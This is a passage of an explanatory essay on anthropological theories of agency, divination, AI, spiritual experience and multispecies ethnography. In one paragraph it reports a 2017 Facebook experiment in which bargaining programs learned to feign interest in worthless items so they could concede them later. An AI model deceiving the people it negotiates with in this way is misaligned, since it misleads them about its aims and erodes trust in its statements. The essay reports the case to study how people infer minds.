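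Her main example is the Makuna. She grants that Viveiros de Castro reports their ideas about jaguars correctly, but thinks he misses *yurupary*, which holds those ideas together. *Yurupary* is a complex of spirits, ritual objects, places and practices that the Makuna regard as the power that moves the world and as their main source of knowledge. The jaguar's point of view is only a small part of it.

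Viveiros de Castro had anticipated some of these criticisms. In 1998 he wrote that South American peoples develop perspectivism to very different degrees, that it mainly concerns large predators and important game, and that some peoples deny that present-day animals are conscious. In 2004 he said that he was describing it as a single cosmology only for simplicity. Ramos also quotes him as saying that his talent is for synthesis and comparison, not for close analysis of ethnographic material. These concessions answer the charge that he thought all Amazonians alike, but not the objection to his method, because a collection of matching fragments can show that an idea is widespread without showing how much it matters to the people who hold it. Lima's study of the Yudjá is a better defence, since she found the idea throughout one people's hunting and cosmology.

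Swancutt reports that the Waorani of Ecuador often describe themselves as prey, whether to jaguars, spirits or human enemies, and think that predators do not behave as proper people should. This does not fit perspectivism well, because perspectivists tend to equate the human point of view with the predator's. The ethnographer Casey High suggests that this morality may be recent, having developed after missionaries settled among the Waorani and families stopped training men to kill. If so, an earlier ethnographer might have found that the theory fit better.

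Ramos also worries that readers outside anthropology may take words like "predation" and "cannibalism", which perspectivists use constantly, literally. She recalls that in the late 1980s Brazil's military chief of staff justified a plan to break up Yanomami land into 19 separate "islands" by saying that the Yanomami were too violent to be left together. He was relying on newspaper reports of another anthropologist's work. The case shows how such language can do harm, but it isn't evidence that perspectivism has done so.

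She does admire the idea of controlled equivocation, which she considers the essence of ethnographic work. But she would rather hear from indigenous people directly than through a theorist who speaks for them. She quotes Luciano, a Baniwa from the north-west Amazon with a doctorate in anthropology, who expects indigenous researchers will soon be studying white people, including anthropologists.

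## Agency without a mind: objects, oracles and algorithms

The Makuna and the Nayaka treat animals and hills as beings that can think and respond. People also blame, obey and bargain through things they don't seriously believe have minds, such as cars, poisons and computer programs. The British anthropologist Alfred Gell developed a theory to cover these cases in *Art and Agency* (1998). His subject was art, but he cared more about what carvings and idols do among people than about whether they are beautiful. For example, a warrior paints his shield to frighten his opponent rather than to have the design admired.

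Gell started from an everyday inference. Someone who sees smoke infers a fire, and someone who sees a smile infers a friendly person. Logicians call this abduction: a fire would produce smoke, there is smoke, so there is probably a fire. The conclusion can be wrong, since smoke has other causes and people fake smiles. Gell was interested in cases where people infer somebody's intention. Smoke from a farmer clearing a field counts, unlike smoke from a lightning strike, and so does a chipped stone on a beach if the person who finds it takes it for a prehistoric axe. Gell called an object that supports such an inference an index.

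### The Toyota and the landmine

Gell's family called their Toyota Olly. He thought it considerate, because it broke down only in minor ways and at convenient times. If it ever stranded him at night, far from home, he would regard this as "gross treachery" and blame the car, not himself or his mechanics. He knew this was irrational. He called it vehicular animism, and supposed that 99 per cent of car owners felt much the same.

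This seems to contradict his own definition of an agent as someone who makes things happen by intending them, since cars intend nothing. Gell replied by distinguishing primary agents, who have intentions, from secondary agents, the artefacts through which primary agents act. He also treated agency as a position in an encounter. When the car strands its driver, the car is the agent and the driver is the "patient", the one acted upon, but these roles reverse when he kicks it. Gell did not think the Toyota had any goals apart from his family's use of it.

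Gell's grimmer example is the landmines that Pol Pot's soldiers laid in Cambodia. The soldiers were to blame because they could have acted differently, while a mine explodes automatically when someone steps on it. But a soldier with a box of mines can kill people he will never meet, in places he left years ago. Gell argued that this kind of agent would not exist without the mines, so he counted them as parts of the soldier, scattered across the countryside.

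The soldiers' power depended on their mines, but it also depended on their boots and rice, so the same reasoning would make those agents too. The mine and the car are also agents in different senses. A soldier uses a mine to carry out an intention, whereas nobody intended the Toyota to break down, and Gell only reacted as if it had betrayed him. In *A theory of art*, the anthropologist Maurice Bloch welcomed Gell's reliance on the human capacity to read other minds, but regretted that he had not taken it further. That capacity would help to explain Gell's reaction to the car, because people who spend their lives working out each other's intentions may also look for intentions in things that have none.

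### Actors and fetishes

The French anthropologist and philosopher Bruno Latour used the word "actor" broadly, for anything that makes a difference to what happens. A speed bump is an actor because drivers slow down for it, and so is a fallen rock that blocks the road, whether or not anyone infers an intention behind it. Latour's usage helps researchers notice everything that shapes an event, but it does not show whether the people involved treat any of those things as agents.

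A fetish is an object that people make and then treat as the source of its own power. The word goes back to Portuguese traders in West Africa, who used it for objects on which local people swore oaths. Karl Marx later applied it to goods for sale. He argued that people create a coat's value through their work and trade, and then see that value as a property of the coat. Gell's attitude to his car was different, because he knew that a factory had made it. A critic who calls something a fetish accuses its users of forgetting where its power came from, and has to show that they have forgotten. A banknote buys bread only because people accept it, but most people who spend one would readily admit this.

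### Salt and matchsticks

In the New Guinea highlands in the late nineteenth century, people made salt by burning water plants, filtering the ashes with water and gourds, and evaporating the brine. They recited magical formulas at different stages. Cearns, who takes the case from Gell, argues that the formulas helped to fix the procedure and gave it authority, but did not replace the salt-makers' knowledge. Trobriand gardeners likewise used spells and ash.

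In *The Technology of Enchantment and the Enchantment of Technology* (1992), Gell explained why magic and technical skill so often go together. People find work a burden and compare it with getting the same result without any work. The Trobrianders, for example, compared their slow and dangerous canoes with a mythical canoe that flew. In this sense magic is the ideal technology, and impressive workmanship seems to come close to it. Gell called this effect the enchantment of technology.

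Gell had felt this effect himself at about eleven, when he saw a matchstick model of Salisbury Cathedral. He had often used matches and glue but could not imagine making such a thing. He gladly put a penny in the collecting box, though the cathedral itself did not interest him. Trobrianders used the effect more deliberately, fixing dazzling carved boards to their canoes so that exchange partners watching from the shore would part with their best shells. Gell doubted that the patterns had much effect on the eye. The partners took fine carving as evidence that the canoe's owner had powerful magic, and he thought an identical plastic board would not have impressed them.

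Cearns extends the idea to AI. Few people know how a language model or a risk score arrives at its output, and she argues that this makes the output seem authoritative. But in Gell's account people are impressed by a maker's skill, while Cearns's users lose sight of the makers. Gell thought photographs had less prestige than paintings because people saw photography as a natural process in which the photographer only pressed a button. On that reasoning, AI that seems to run by itself should enchant people less. Admiration is also different from belief. Gell admired the matchstick model, but it did not persuade him of anything.

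An article in Anthropology News applies Gell's idea to Japanese tourists in Australia who followed their satellite navigation onto a causeway covered by the tide. The writer attributes this to a magical aura around technology. A more ordinary explanation is that the tourists trusted the device because it had nearly always been right before. Knowing whether they would have trusted an untested device as readily would help distinguish the two explanations.

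### The poison oracle

The Azande of central Africa also relied on a procedure whose workings they could not observe. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, a British anthropologist who lived among them in the late 1920s, described it in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). A husband who suspected his wife of adultery took some young fowls to a secluded place. An operator gave one of them *benge*, a red poison made from a forest creeper, while a questioner told the poison to kill the fowl if the wife had been unfaithful and to spare it if she had not. The operator then dosed a second fowl, and the questioner reversed the instructions. The verdict stood only if one fowl died and the other lived. Azande spoke to benge at length, but Evans-Pritchard reported that they considered it a thing and not a person.

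The repeat test was a better safeguard than it looks. Suppose that the poison kills each fowl with probability *p*, whatever the question. The chance of a death followed by a survival, which convicts the wife, is *p*(1 − *p*). A survival followed by a death, which clears her, has the same chance. If the poison kills nine fowls in ten, on average 82 consultations in 100 will give no verdict, and the other 18 will divide evenly between convicting and clearing her. The procedure therefore protected her from a strong batch of poison, but it was no better than a coin toss at showing whether she had been unfaithful.

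When events contradicted a verdict, Azande would say that someone had gathered the wrong creeper, that the operator had broken a taboo on sex or certain foods, or that a witch had interfered. These explanations drew on other Azande beliefs, so a failure of the oracle could even strengthen their belief in witchcraft. They were not gullible in general, and many thought that most witch-doctors were frauds. But they had no interest in testing what benge would do to a fowl if nobody asked it a question, which seemed to them a waste of good poison. Evans-Pritchard ran his own household by the oracle for a time and found this as satisfactory as any other method, since a procedure can end hesitation and argument even if its answers carry no information.

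### Children at risk

An article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens compares the Azande oracle with predictive software, which is also meant to reveal hidden truths. Cearns and Hannah Knox did fieldwork on the use of such software in one of the UK's poorest boroughs (Cambridge Journal of Anthropology, 2024). The council used a private company's software to combine records about parents from several public agencies. The software used machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in data, to produce a risk profile for each child. The profiles were based on such things as a parent's mental illness or money troubles, and were meant to let social workers step in before anyone mistreated the child. The council's data scientists believed they could predict and prevent harm. Social workers objected that treating a person as predictable means treating them as incapable of change.

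Cearns compares such systems to divination because both turn uncertainty into a provisional answer and depend on specialist interpreters and on trust in an opaque process. The anthropology blog CASTAC adds that oracles and algorithms let specialists make statements they do not seem to have authored. An Azande husband could say that benge had accused his wife, and a council can say that the system flagged a family, so nobody present has to take responsibility for the accusation. The comparison holds for these aspects of how people use the procedure.

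The comparison fails for the inputs to the procedure. The wife's conduct has no effect on whether a fowl dies, whereas a risk profile depends on facts about the family, some of which may be connected with harm. CASTAC also notes that people design algorithms, while dice fall at random. Somebody chose which records to include and what score should prompt a visit. In Gell's terms, the software is a secondary agent, and a parent can demand reasons from the primary agents, the people who made those choices.

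A council can also compare the software's predictions with what happens. Suppose a borough has 10,000 children, 100 of whom will suffer serious harm. The software flags 500 children, including 50 of those 100. Picking 500 children at random would find about 5, so the software finds ten times as many. But it misses the other 50, and 450 of its 500 flags are false alarms. People may still disagree about whether to use the software, but they can base their arguments on these figures.

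Measuring the software's accuracy becomes harder once staff act on its predictions. If a social worker visits a flagged family and no harm follows, either the visit helped or the flag was wrong. A council that always credited the visit would be treating its software much as the Azande treated benge. Staff may also record more neglect in the families they watch most closely. Testing the software on past cases that it did not learn from, before anyone acts on its scores, avoids the first problem, but the records may still be skewed by how closely staff watched each family. The Azande could also have counted how often benge was right, at least for questions about the future, but if the question had no effect on the poison, its verdicts would have been no more accurate than coin tosses.

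In *Artificial intelligence and the conjectural sciences*, Luke Stark argues that many machine-learning analyses are conjectures that people mistake for reliable truth. The analyses work backwards from a pattern to an explanation, which is the kind of inference Gell called abduction. This is a serious objection to programs said to read character from faces. It has less force against a system that keeps predicting new cases correctly, because passing such tests is a reason to trust a conjecture. The social workers' objection still applies to such a system, because an accurate rate for 500 families does not show which of them will change.

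### "The magic of AI"

*The magic of AI* (2026), an introductory article in the journal *Anthropological Theory*, proposes magic as a concept for studying AI's place in social life, particularly the political consequences of believing in it. If magic is, as Gell's essay suggests, the ideal of getting results without work, a program that writes a report from a one-line request comes close to it. But Gell warned in a note that when modern companies pursue "costless" production, they shift the costs onto people who lose their jobs and the environment. Cearns points to low-paid workers who label data for AI systems. A study of AI's magic could trace who does the work users do not see.

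The word "magic" has drawbacks too. An entry on magic in The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology warns that the word has negative connotations and notes that early modern Europeans associated arcane practices with marginal groups such as Jews and peasants. Applied to AI, the word can imply that users are dupes. Some may be, but a programmer who relies on a model because its code has passed her tests all year has evidence for trusting it. "Magic" is a reasonable name for confidence that goes beyond what a system can do, so to use the word fairly, a researcher has to answer the technical question of what the system can do.

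Hong (2024), in *Strategic misrecognition and speculative rituals in generative AI*, has a similar difficulty. He argues that the question of whether AI is "really" intelligent matters mainly for its present effects, as a ritual in which people repeatedly misrecognise plausible text. People can argue about machine intelligence in ways that serve someone's interests, but Hong can't call the result misrecognition without answering the question he wants to set aside.

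### Agency in conversation

In *Bullshit Genres*, the American anthropologist Ilana Gershon (2023) examines agency through what people do with words. She imagines asking a stranger at a Chicago bus stop why the buses always come so late these days, and being told "Don't I know it!" Both speakers have to know what a complaint is, how strangers talk, and what has happened to the buses. The exchange also gives them a small shared grievance they could in principle act on. Gershon's afterword *Linguistic anthropology of AI* develops the idea that agency lies in how people use these shared ways of communicating to do complex tasks together. She argues that language models have a different kind of communicative agency.

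In 2023 Gershon's main reason was that "no machine utterance is referential". The chatbot ChatGPT, as she described it, predicted words from other words and had no contact with buses. That description no longer fits many systems. A system that looks up the number 55 bus and reports that it is running twelve minutes late is connected to an actual bus. But it is not stuck at the stop and has no grievance of its own to share, so part of Gershon's contrast still holds.

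The anthropologist Courtney Handman draws on a 2017 experiment at Facebook to discuss what makes people suspect that a machine has a hidden self. Researchers gave two programs many examples of human bargaining and had them barter. The programs began to feign interest in worthless items, which they could later give up at no loss. People took this deception as a sign of an inner life. They were inferring an intention from a trace, as Gell described, and like inferring fire from smoke, this can be wrong. The programs could have picked up the bluff from the human examples, or kept using it because it won better deals.

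Gershon suggests comparing AI with animated characters instead. Artists, writers and voice actors together create SpongeBob SquarePants, the audience imagines the rest, and it makes little sense to ask whether he is being spontaneous. Many people also contribute to a chatbot's voice, including those who wrote its training text, its developers and the user who imagines a personality behind it. The chatbot may give a reply that none of them intended, unlike a landmine, which does what the soldier who laid it wanted.

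## Gods and spirits: how unseen beings come to feel real

People who pray usually have nothing in front of them like the Toyota Gell could kick or the fowl an Azande husband could watch die. Since the 1980s, the American anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann has studied how gods and spirits still come to feel present. She argues that it takes practice. People learn to attend closely to their inner lives, to talk inwardly with a being they cannot see, and to recognise some of their thoughts as its replies.

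Luhrmann began in London, among educated people who called themselves witches and magicians. Weisman and Luhrmann (2025) write in *Shifting Between Models of Mind* that she went there with a question about belief, but the magicians cared more about experience. They felt power flow through their bodies, and spirits told them what to do. Their manuals and classes focused on what to do rather than what to think. As they practised, they slowly became willing to behave as if magical forces were real, a change Luhrmann called interpretive drift.

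### Learning to hear God

Luhrmann found something similar in charismatic evangelical churches in Chicago and California, which she described in *When God Talks Back* (2012). Members of these churches expect God to speak to them personally. Newcomers had to learn to treat some thoughts that felt like their own as God's. Suppose a woman is washing up when the words "call your sister" come into her head. At church she learns to ask whether the thought was sudden, was unlike her, fits what the Bible teaches about God, and left her at peace. If so, it may have been God. Members also practised talking with God, for example by having coffee with Jesus or imagining themselves in God's throne room. They told Luhrmann that people had to learn to pray, and that some were better at it than others.

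In ALIUS's interview *The anthropology of mind*, Luhrmann discusses how imagination might turn into something like perception. The psychologist Richard Bentall had proposed that hallucinations in schizophrenia may depend on how the mind labels an image or phrase rather than on how vivid it is. In his account, imagined words seem like a voice when the mind labels them as coming from outside. Luhrmann suggests that a similar change in labelling might happen in prayer.

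To test whether prayer itself makes a difference, Tanya Luhrmann randomly assigned some people to imaginative prayer and others to lectures on the gospels. Those who prayed reported more vivid spiritual experiences. Because of the random assignment, the result cannot be due to imaginative people choosing to pray more. But the participants knew which exercise they were doing, and those who had practised imagining God may have felt they should have something to report.

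*Hearing spiritually significant voices* surveyed Christians who had heard a voice, many of them Anglicans recruited through a church periodical. The respondents had almost no ability to predict the voice or bring it on. Luhrmann's account can allow for this apparent counterevidence, because regular practice could make such experiences more likely without giving people control over when they happen.

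Even people who hear God treat him somewhat differently from a human neighbour. Luhrmann observes that Christians may say God can do anything, but they never ask him to feed the dog. In *To Believe Is Not to Think*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021) asked people in five countries to complete sentences about religious and everyday matters. In every country, participants tended to choose different verbs for the two. English speakers, for example, "believe" that God exists but "think" that the shop is open.

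### Porosity and absorption in five countries

Those sentences were part of the Mind and Spirit Project, in which Luhrmann and her colleagues studied spiritual experience in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They published their main results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. They wanted to know why some people report hearing gods or feeling the dead nearby while others do not, and proposed two factors.

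One factor is porosity, the idea that thoughts and feelings can pass between the mind and the world without ordinary speech, perception or action. The researchers measured it partly with short stories. In one, Jane's neighbour Mary has been very angry with her for a long time, Jane falls ill, and people are asked whether Mary's anger could be the cause. The researchers also asked people whether certain things happen, such as evil thoughts going out into the world "like Wi-Fi". The other factor is absorption, a tendency to become immersed in what one imagines or senses. They measured it with a list of 34 statements that psychologists published in 1974 while studying who is easy to hypnotise. In *These two factors are linked to the experience of otherworldly phenomena*, Reynolds (2021) quotes a statement about getting so caught up in music that one notices nothing else.

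The project collected its evidence in four studies, whose samples appear in Schille-Hudson, Weisman and Luhrmann (2024), in *Rates of Spiritual Presence Events*:

- **Study 1:** long interviews with 334 strongly religious adults.
- **Study 2:** short interviews with 1,026 adults, 766 from the general population and 260 from charismatic evangelical churches.
- **Study 3:** a written survey of 519 undergraduates.
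- **Study 4:** a written survey of 505 undergraduates.

In all, 2,384 people took part. The long interviews alone produced 30,000 pages of data, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers identify two factors in experience of otherworldly phenomena* (2021). Trained anthropologists conducted the interviews and asked people who had heard God whether they had heard him with their ears, and whether they had turned to see where the voice came from. In each of the five countries, they spoke to evangelicals, who shared much of their theology across countries, and to followers of another religion. According to Inverse's *Study finds 2 psychological factors influence supernatural encounters*, these included Methodists in the United States, Buddhists in Thailand and people who kept ancestral customs in rural Vanuatu.

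People who scored higher on porosity or absorption reported more spiritual experiences, both within and across countries. Participants in Ghana, Thailand and Vanuatu generally held more porous ideas of the mind than those in the United States and urban China. Absorption showed no clear pattern by country, which suggests that it varies more between individuals than between cultures.

A replication of Study 4 shows the strength of these associations most clearly. Weisman and Luhrmann surveyed 1,779 American adults online in December 2022 and reported the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread. People one standard deviation above average on the porosity statements were 0.61 standard deviations above average in spiritual experiences. The figure was 0.50 for the porosity stories and 0.35 for absorption. These are strong associations for a psychological survey,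 but the one for absorption fell to between 0.13 and 0.20 once the analysis accounted for porosity.

Some of the association comes from overlap between the questions. People who doubt that spirits exist are unlikely to agree with the porosity statement that spirits can read our thoughts, or to report meeting a spirit. The story about Mary's anger is a fairer test because it mentions no spirits. Terhune and Jamieson (2021), in *Hallucinations and the meaning and structure of absorption*, found a similar problem in the absorption scale. Two of its items are about sensing a presence, so using it to predict sensed presences is "somewhat circular". Luhrmann's team replied that the relationship was general and did not depend on any one part of the scale.

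A correlation also doesn't show which thing causes the other. Someone who hears a dead parent speak has good reason to conclude that minds are porous. Luhrmann and Weisman accept that influence probably runs both ways, but argue that people usually learn their society's ideas about the mind in childhood, long before such experiences. Some people may also agree with whatever a survey asks, though the replication gives some evidence that this doesn't explain the correlation. Porosity and absorption predicted spiritual experiences better than two unrelated scales did, even when the researchers left out the items on those scales for which agreeing lowered the score. But no study has randomly assigned people to grow up with a porous idea of the mind, and the prayer experiment tested the effect of practice, not porosity.

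### Which experiences are common

Schille-Hudson and her colleagues went back to the four studies to compare 18 kinds of experience. The table covers seven of them and shows the percentage of participants who said they had ever had each one.

| Experience | US | Ghana | Thailand | China | Vanuatu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts placed in the mind by God or a spirit | 54 | 79 | 37 | 35 | 84 |
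| Dreams sent by God or a spirit | 48 | 81 | 60 | 29 | 64 |
| Being awake but unable to move | 41 | 58 | 55 | 48 | 74 |
| Tasting God or a spirit | 18 | 52 | 5 | 1 | 39 |
| Smelling God or a spirit | 10 | 20 | 29 | 7 | 21 |
| A spirit taking control of the body | 10 | 29 | 11 | 10 | 30 |
| Leaving the body and seeing it from outside | 25 | 15 | 4 | 16 | 15 |

The project sought out evangelicals, and most of the Chinese participants outside Study 1 were atheists, so these are not national rates. The order of the rows is more informative. Schille-Hudson and colleagues explain it by the number of judgements each experience requires. A person who hears God in a thought only has to decide that the thought was not her own, while a person who hears him aloud must also decide that the voice came from outside her head and that she really heard it.

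Local interests then make some experiences more common, a process Luhrmann calls kindling. People notice sensations that matter where they live, and having one such experience makes the next more likely. Thai has a rich vocabulary for smells, and Thais reported smelling spirits more often than any other group. In Ghana, where traditional priests let gods speak through them, 31 of the 40 priests in Study 1 had experienced possession. Kindling does not obviously explain why 52 per cent of participants in Ghana had tasted God or a spirit, compared with 1 per cent in China.

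### Minds that nobody can see into

In many Pacific societies, people say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind, and they avoid guessing aloud. The anthropologists Joel Robbins and Alan Rumsey brought such cases together in 2008 under the name "the opacity of other minds". Robbins had worked with the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, who became charismatic Christians in the 1970s. Their new religion required them to confess angry and envious thoughts they had usually left unsaid. It also gave them a God who could see the thoughts that their neighbours could not know.

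People who say that minds are opaque still make guesses about what others think and feel. A man who waits until his brother has eaten before asking him for money has some idea of his brother's mood, even if he would never describe it. Anthropologists disagree about how far the claim that minds are opaque is a theory of what people can know and how far it is a rule about what they may say.

People can regard minds as both opaque and porous. Someone can believe that envy makes people ill and that spirits read thoughts, yet decline to say what a particular neighbour is thinking. The story about Jane states at the outset that Mary is angry, so nobody has to infer what Mary feels. An ethnographer who asks what an ancestor wants, and hears that nobody can say, should not conclude that people doubt the ancestor exists, since they might give the same answer about a cousin.

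Different norms for thinking about other minds may also affect how people imagine gods. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, compared ideas about human and divine minds in North America and Fiji, partly because these norms differ between the two places. Their Fijian participants included Hindus, whose gods have physical needs. Worshippers feed, bathe and clothe them, so not every god is an invisible mind that people must learn to hear.

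### Faces in the clouds

The American anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed an explanation of gods that doesn't depend on training. The idea behind his 1993 book, *Faces in the Clouds*, is old. The 1757 passage by Hume that Tylor quoted, which The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* also cites, goes on to mention "human faces in the moon, armies in the clouds". Guthrie added a reason why such mistakes are worth making. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear wastes a few minutes, but one who mistakes a bear for a boulder may die. If the second mistake is 100 times as bad, she should back away whenever the chance of a bear is greater than 1 in 101, even though nearly all her alarms could be false. Guthrie thought that people perceive the whole world on this principle, and that gods are one result.

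Pascal Boyer, a French-born anthropologist, agreed in *Religion Explained* (2001) that people tend to detect agents that aren't there, but did not think this was enough to explain belief in gods. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear looks again and forgets about the bear, whereas people go on talking about gods for centuries. Boyer argued that the ideas that last break a few ordinary expectations and keep the rest. A ghost walks through walls but sees, remembers and holds grudges as a person does, which makes it both striking and easy to reason about. People also assume that gods and spirits know who has lied or stolen, which gives people a reason to keep these beings in mind.

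Guthrie's theory works best for presences that nobody was looking for. *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* distinguishes these from the presences that Luhrmann's evangelicals sought, and cites the mountaineer Reinhold Messner as someone who sensed one in extreme conditions. Boyer's theory explains why people in different places attribute such similar minds to spirits. Neither theory explains why one member of a congregation hears God every week and another never does, which is Luhrmann's question. The theories are largely compatible, since people may find it easy to think of a god but hard to feel sure that he is present. Boyer himself wrote in a 2013 comment on Luhrmann's work that belief is "hard work".

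Guthrie's and Luhrmann's theories compete to explain particular experiences. Reynolds mentions a Thai nurse who calmly saw ghostly figures in the hospital where she worked. Guthrie might ask how well lit the ward was, while Luhrmann might ask what the nurse had learned to expect of the dead. If over-detection is the main cause, felt presences should be most common where people are alone, frightened or unable to see well, and should not depend much on what people have learned. If Luhrmann is right, felt presences should become more common with practice and differ between societies.

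The five-country results mostly favour Luhrmann. Thoughts from God were far more common than smells or possession, and a thought is not an ambiguous sight or sound that someone could mistake for a being. The rates also differed greatly by country. Many societies cultivate such experiences. *Culture and Hallucinations* reports that the anthropologist Erika Bourguignon examined records of 488 societies and found that hallucinations had a part in ordinary ritual in 62 per cent of them, usually without drugs. But China, the most secular of the five countries, fits Guthrie better. There, the sense of a being nearby was slightly more common than thoughts, dreams and feelings that people attributed to a god or spirit, at 33 per cent against 28 per cent.

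A more direct test would combine the prayer experiment with a task in which people listen for voices in recorded noise, including some recordings with no voice. If prayer made God more vivid without increasing false alarms, over-detection could not explain the effect. If the people who heard the most false voices also felt the most presences, whether or not they had practised prayer, Guthrie's theory would gain support. The replication gives his theory tentative support, because porosity and absorption were also associated with odd non-religious experiences, such as hearing a voice when nobody was there.

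### Gods as members of society

Luhrmann, Guthrie and Boyer ask how human minds come to perceive or imagine gods, whereas Marshall Sahlins started from society. In his last book, *The New Science of the Enchanted Universe* (2022), he called gods, ancestors and other spirits "metapersons", a term close to Webb Keane's "metahumans". He argued that most peoples in history have lived with metapersons as members of their own society, usually the most powerful ones. Inuit hunters, for example, had no rulers who could command them, but they obeyed Sedna, the mistress of the sea animals, who withheld seals when people broke taboos. Sahlins used such cases to argue against the theory that people model their gods on their own rulers.

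Sahlins's description also fits some Christians. *Albert Piette and lived (non-)religion* summarises the French anthropologist Albert Piette's study of parishioners, for whom God was "present and absent, manufactured and autonomous". They made him present through prayer and song, and he moved them to act. Piette made no claim about whether God exists, and Sahlins's argument does not settle that question either.

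An unseen being can be a member of society without people feeling its presence. A hunter could keep Sedna's rules all his life without once sensing her, much as most citizens obey a government they never meet. Still, having an accepted place in society seems to make unseen beings easier to feel. In the comparative study, participants reported the most spiritual experiences in Ghana and Vanuatu, where religion was strongest. This suggests that people do not cultivate felt presence mainly in places where others doubt their god, such as the United States, where many people doubt that God talks to evangelicals.

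## Animals: relations in which the other party answers

Animals respond to people in ways that anyone present can watch. A bystander can see whether a dog comes when its owner calls. By contrast, a Christian who prays has to learn which of her thoughts count as an answer, and the Nayaka hear from their hills through performers in trance. Researchers therefore have evidence about animals that they lack about gods and hills, though they still have to work out what an animal's response means.

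### Writing about other species

Anthropologists have written about animals since the nineteenth century. Kirksey and Helmreich (2010), in *The Emergence of Multispecies Ethnography*, recall that the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan published a book about beavers in 1868. Morgan thought beavers passed on knowledge of how to build dams and canals, and he protested against cruelty to animals. Most later anthropologists wrote about animals to explain people. They asked, for example, why a group refused to eat pigs or why a clan took its name from a bird.

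Multispecies ethnographers also want to describe the animals, plants, fungi and microbes themselves. They study how the lives of these organisms shape human politics, trade and culture, and how those lives change in response. Donna Haraway, an American theorist who trained as a biologist, gave them a starting point in *When Species Meet* (2008). She described training with her dog for agility contests, in which a handler directs a dog over jumps and through tunnels. She and her dog had to learn to read each other's movements, and both changed in the process, which Haraway called "becoming with".

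The American anthropologist Anna Tsing took the idea further and wrote that "human nature is an interspecies relationship". She studies matsutake, an expensive mushroom that grows among the roots of living trees, often in forests that people have disturbed. Nobody has managed to farm it, so buyers depend on pickers who know where to look. Tsing and her colleagues followed the trade across North America, Europe and East Asia. The mushroom is an actor in Latour's sense, because how and where it grows determines where pickers go and what they earn. Tsing can show this without claiming that a mushroom perceives anything, whereas Haraway needs the stronger claim that her dog interprets what she does.

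A multispecies ethnographer can't ask a dog what it meant, as she might ask a boy about a wink. The dog's owner can say what she thinks it meant, but her answer is primarily evidence about her. To check a claim about the dog's meaning, the ethnographer can also ask biologists, who have their own ways of interpreting dogs, or change one thing in the dog's surroundings and see whether it behaves differently.

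### The monkey and the palm tree

Eduardo Kohn, who did four years of fieldwork among the Runa of the Upper Amazon in Ecuador, thought anthropologists could say more about other species if they stopped treating signs as purely human. In *How Forests Think* (2013), he borrowed a classification of signs from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. An icon stands for something by resembling it, as a portrait does. An index stands for something it is connected with, as a paw print does for the animal that left it. A symbol depends on a convention, as most words do.

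One of Kohn's examples is a hunt in which a young woolly monkey had hidden in a tree. A man named Hilario decided to cut down a nearby palm to frighten her into the open, where his son could shoot her. He told his son that he would make the palm go *pu oh*. The expression is an icon because it imitates the sound of a tree falling. Hilario's ordinary words for the tree and the monkey are symbols. When the palm crashed, the monkey leapt from her perch. Kohn argued that she had taken the crash as an index of some danger, though she knew no symbols and couldn't have known what the danger was.

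Kohn concluded that every living thing interprets signs, that whatever interprets signs is a self, and that interpreting them is a kind of thinking. He applied this to evolution too. An anteater's long snout fits ant tunnels, so he treated the snout as a sign of the tunnels, one that anteaters had come to interpret over many generations.

Critics object that so many things count as thinking under this definition that Kohn has only changed the word's meaning, not discovered anything. The objection has little force for the monkey, who could be wrong about the crash and would probably learn to ignore falling trees if they fell around her every day without harm. It has more force for the anteater's snout, which came to suit tunnels because anteaters with less suitable snouts left fewer young, not because any anteater learned about tunnels. Kohn can reply that human thought grew out of simpler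 ways of using signs. This may be true, but someone who wants to know what a particular animal can understand still has to distinguish the two cases.

### Keeping a distance

Haraway admired the primatologist Barbara Smuts, who began her study of wild baboons by trying to ignore them. The baboons kept looking at her and remained wary. They relaxed after she learned to respond in ways they recognised. Haraway took this to show that a scientist gets to know social animals by engaging with them.

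The anthropologist Matei Candea found a different ideal among biologists who study meerkats in the South African Kalahari. The biologists get the meerkats used to people so that they can walk among the animals, and then try to affect them as little as possible, which they believe lets them observe what meerkats would do anyway. Candea argued in *I fell in love with Carlos the Meerkat* (2010) that detachment and engagement are not opposites, since biologists have to spend a lot of time near a wild meerkat before it will disregard them. He called this relationship "interpatience" because each side puts up with the other.

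The same meerkats starred in an internationally popular television soap opera. Viewers who had never met the animals could follow them as characters, while biologists who saw them every day tried not to. People's attachment to the meerkats was therefore a poor measure of how much they knew about them.

In *Suspending Belief*, Candea (2013) studied researchers on two British-led projects who tried to live by the sceptical view of animal minds. Scholars who favour engagement often say that nobody who works with animals could sincerely do this. Scepticism of this kind can mean withholding judgement, not denying that animals have minds. A biologist may record that a meerkat called and ran to its burrow without adding that it was afraid, even if she privately thinks it was. Malinowski showed similar restraint when he refused to credit Trobrianders with an interpretation they had not endorsed.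 But if the meerkat was afraid, the biologist's record omits the reason it ran. She can leave fear out of her notes without deciding whether the meerkat felt it, as long as nobody later reads the omission as evidence that meerkats feel none.

### The honey-hunters' call

In parts of Africa, people find wild bees' nests with the help of the greater honeyguide, a bird that eats beeswax. The bird knows where the nests are but risks being stung to death if it tries to open one. People can drive the bees off with smoke and cut the nest open with axes. A honeyguide approaches a person with a chattering call, then flies from tree to tree towards a nest. The people take the honey, and the bird eats wax they leave behind.

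Yao honey-hunters in the Niassa reserve in northern Mozambique make a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrrr-hm", when they want a honeyguide's help. Spottiswoode (2017), in *One good turn*, reports that the hunters say they learned the call from their fathers, that it is the best way to attract a honeyguide and keep its attention, and that it tells the bird they are its friends. The claim about friendship is hard to test, but the claim that the call works best can be checked against how honeyguides behave.

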